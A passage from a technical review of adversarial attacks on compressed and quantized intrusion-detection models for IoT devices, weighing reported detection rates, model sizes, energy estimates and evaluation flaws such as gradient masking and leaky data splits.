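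*Towards Robust Stability Prediction in Smart Grids* (2025) ran an adversarially trained detector on a single-board computer. The detector responded in under 7 ms on average, but a single-board computer has far more memory than a microcontroller.

### Detection when the attacker has more of the data

Omara and Kantarci varied how much of the classifier's training data the attacker could use. They call access to all of it a white-box attack, although a white-box attacker in the image studies also has the network's weights. The table gives the percentage of adversarial readings that the classifier detected:

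| Attack | Original, 20% of data | Original, 100% | Compressed, 20% | Compressed, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 | 84.0 |
| BIM | 92.0 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 83.3 |
| C&W | 91.5 | 85.0 | 89.6 | 82.3 |
| CGAN | 85.9 | 60.9 | – | – |

(CGAN is a GAN that generates records of a chosen class.)

Compression lowers the detection rate by less than 2 percentage points when the attacker has 20% of the data and by about 3 points when the attacker has all of it. With the 3-point drop, the share of FGSM attacks missed rises from 13% to 16%, an increase of almost a quarter.

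The CGAN attack is the most serious. An attacker with all the data gets 39% of the readings past even the original classifier, so 60.9% is a fairer summary of that classifier's detection rate at full access than 87%. Omara and Kantarci plot the CGAN results for the compressed version without listing them, but they describe the loss as minimal for every attack.

The paper doesn't state the perturbation budget for FGSM or BIM, so these rates can't be compared with the image results. It also doesn't describe an attack built on the compressed network, so the small effect of compression may be partly due to attacks transferring imperfectly to it.

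### An 8-bit intrusion detector for the Cortex-M4

Ullah, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Intrusion Detection for Resource-Constrained IoT*, started from a much smaller network. They converted a one-dimensional convolutional network to TensorFlow Lite formats and used an Arm Cortex-M4 as the reference device:

| | Floating point | Int8 |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 58.02 KB | 25.72 KB |
| Clean accuracy | – | 99.10% |
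| Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.3 | – | 97.50% |
| Estimated time per inference | 0.995 ms | 0.083 ms |
| Estimated energy per inference | 0.1135 mJ | 0.0083 mJ |

The abstract gives accuracy only for int8 but reports that quantization did not reduce detection performance.

Int8 usually makes weights four times smaller, but this model shrank only 2.3 times. If the 32.3 KB saving comes entirely from storing each weight in one byte instead of four, the network has about 11,000 weights, and about 15 KB of the file doesn't shrink. The program that runs the model also needs flash, which added about 90 KB to the keyword and image models in the MLPerf Tiny measurements. If it adds a similar amount here, int8 would reduce the total from about 148 KB to 116 KB, and both versions would fit easily on the STM32F446RE.

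The time and energy figures are estimates, not measurements on a board. Dividing energy by time gives 114 mW for floating point and 100 mW for int8, so nearly all the estimated energy saving comes from the estimated speedup. That speedup may be optimistic, because 0.083 ms is only about 15,000 clock cycles at 180 MHz, the STM32F446RE's top speed. That is fewer than two cycles per weight, and a convolution uses each of its weights many times.

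The saving would also be small compared with the energy a radio uses. In the Raspberry Pi tests of RobustEdge, sending one small image took 6.7 mJ. That is enough energy for 59 floating-point inferences by Ullah and colleagues' estimate, or about 800 in int8.

Kuznetsov and Arnesano (2026) ran intrusion detectors on real microcontrollers in *Lightweight Machine Learning Intrusion Detection for IoT/IIoT Networks*. The fastest was a decision tree, which took 5.6 µs on an ESP32-C3. A decision tree compares one field at a time with a threshold, such as whether a connection has more than 25 packets. In *Intrusion Detection on Resource-Constrained IoT Devices with Hardware-Aware ML and DL*, Diab, Chehade and colleagues (2025) report 95.3% accuracy for a set of such trees that takes up 75 KB of flash. Trees have no useful gradient, so PGD adversarial training doesn't apply to them directly, and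 an attacker would need a transferred or gradient-free attack.

### Why did PGD do so little damage?

Ullah and colleagues' network lost only 1.6 points of accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.3, and the abstract mentions no adversarial training. Such a small loss would be surprising if the network had no defense. In *Breaking TinyML*, PGD with a budget of 8/255, about a tenth as large, more than halved the accuracy of an undefended int8 image classifier.

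The two budgets may not be comparable, though. A change of 0.3 is 30% of a field's range if the fields run from 0 to 1. It is 0.3 standard deviations, which may be a small change, if the developers scaled each field by its standard deviation. A record also has fewer values to alter. Changing each of 80 fields between 0 and 1 by 0.3 gives a total change of 24, compared with about 96 for changing each of an image's 3,072 values by 8/255.

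Gradient masking could also explain the high score. The abstract doesn't specify whether PGD attacked the int8 model directly or used examples transferred from the floating-point version, and it mentions no gradient-free attack, so the 97.50% is probably a loose upper bound. It also mentions no rules for keeping records valid, but the absence of such rules should make PGD stronger, so it can't explain the high score.

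### High accuracy on easy data

The 99.10% clean accuracy may be due more to the data than to the network. The abstract doesn't name the dataset, but other very small networks reach similar scores. In *Reliable Federated TinyML Deployment for IoT Security*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) report 99.16% for a 38 KB model on CIC-IDS2017, a widely used set of traffic records.

Park and colleagues split their records at random into training and test sets, with the same proportions of normal and malicious traffic in each. A single flood attack can produce thousands of almost identical records. An 80:20 split of 10,000 such records puts about 8,000 in the training set and 2,000 in the test set, so the detector can score well by recognizing that particular flood. Traffic from a different network would be a harder test. Kuznetsov and Arnesano found large shifts between their training data and another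 dataset.

A detector can also have high accuracy and still miss many attacks. If 10% of records are malicious, a detector that labels everything normal is 90% accurate. In an early run, Park and colleagues' detector caught only 46.7% of malicious records (its recall), although they list its accuracy as 93.5%. They also list an F1 score of 84.1%, which can't be the malicious-class score for that run, because F1 can't exceed 64% at that recall. Gradually lowering the learning rate during training raised recall to 93.85%.

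The paper's smallest models take up 14 KB, but it leaves adversarial training and full tests on a microcontroller to future work. It also gives no results for the FGSM test promised in its introduction.

The 97.50% accuracy under PGD has the same problem. If 10% of Ullah and colleagues' records are malicious and all the errors are missed attacks, the detector misses a quarter of the attacks. If the errors are spread evenly, it misses only 2.5%, but a device that checks one normal record per second would raise more than 2,000 false alarms a day. Reporting the detection rate for malicious records and the false-alarm rate separately would show which case is closer to the truth.
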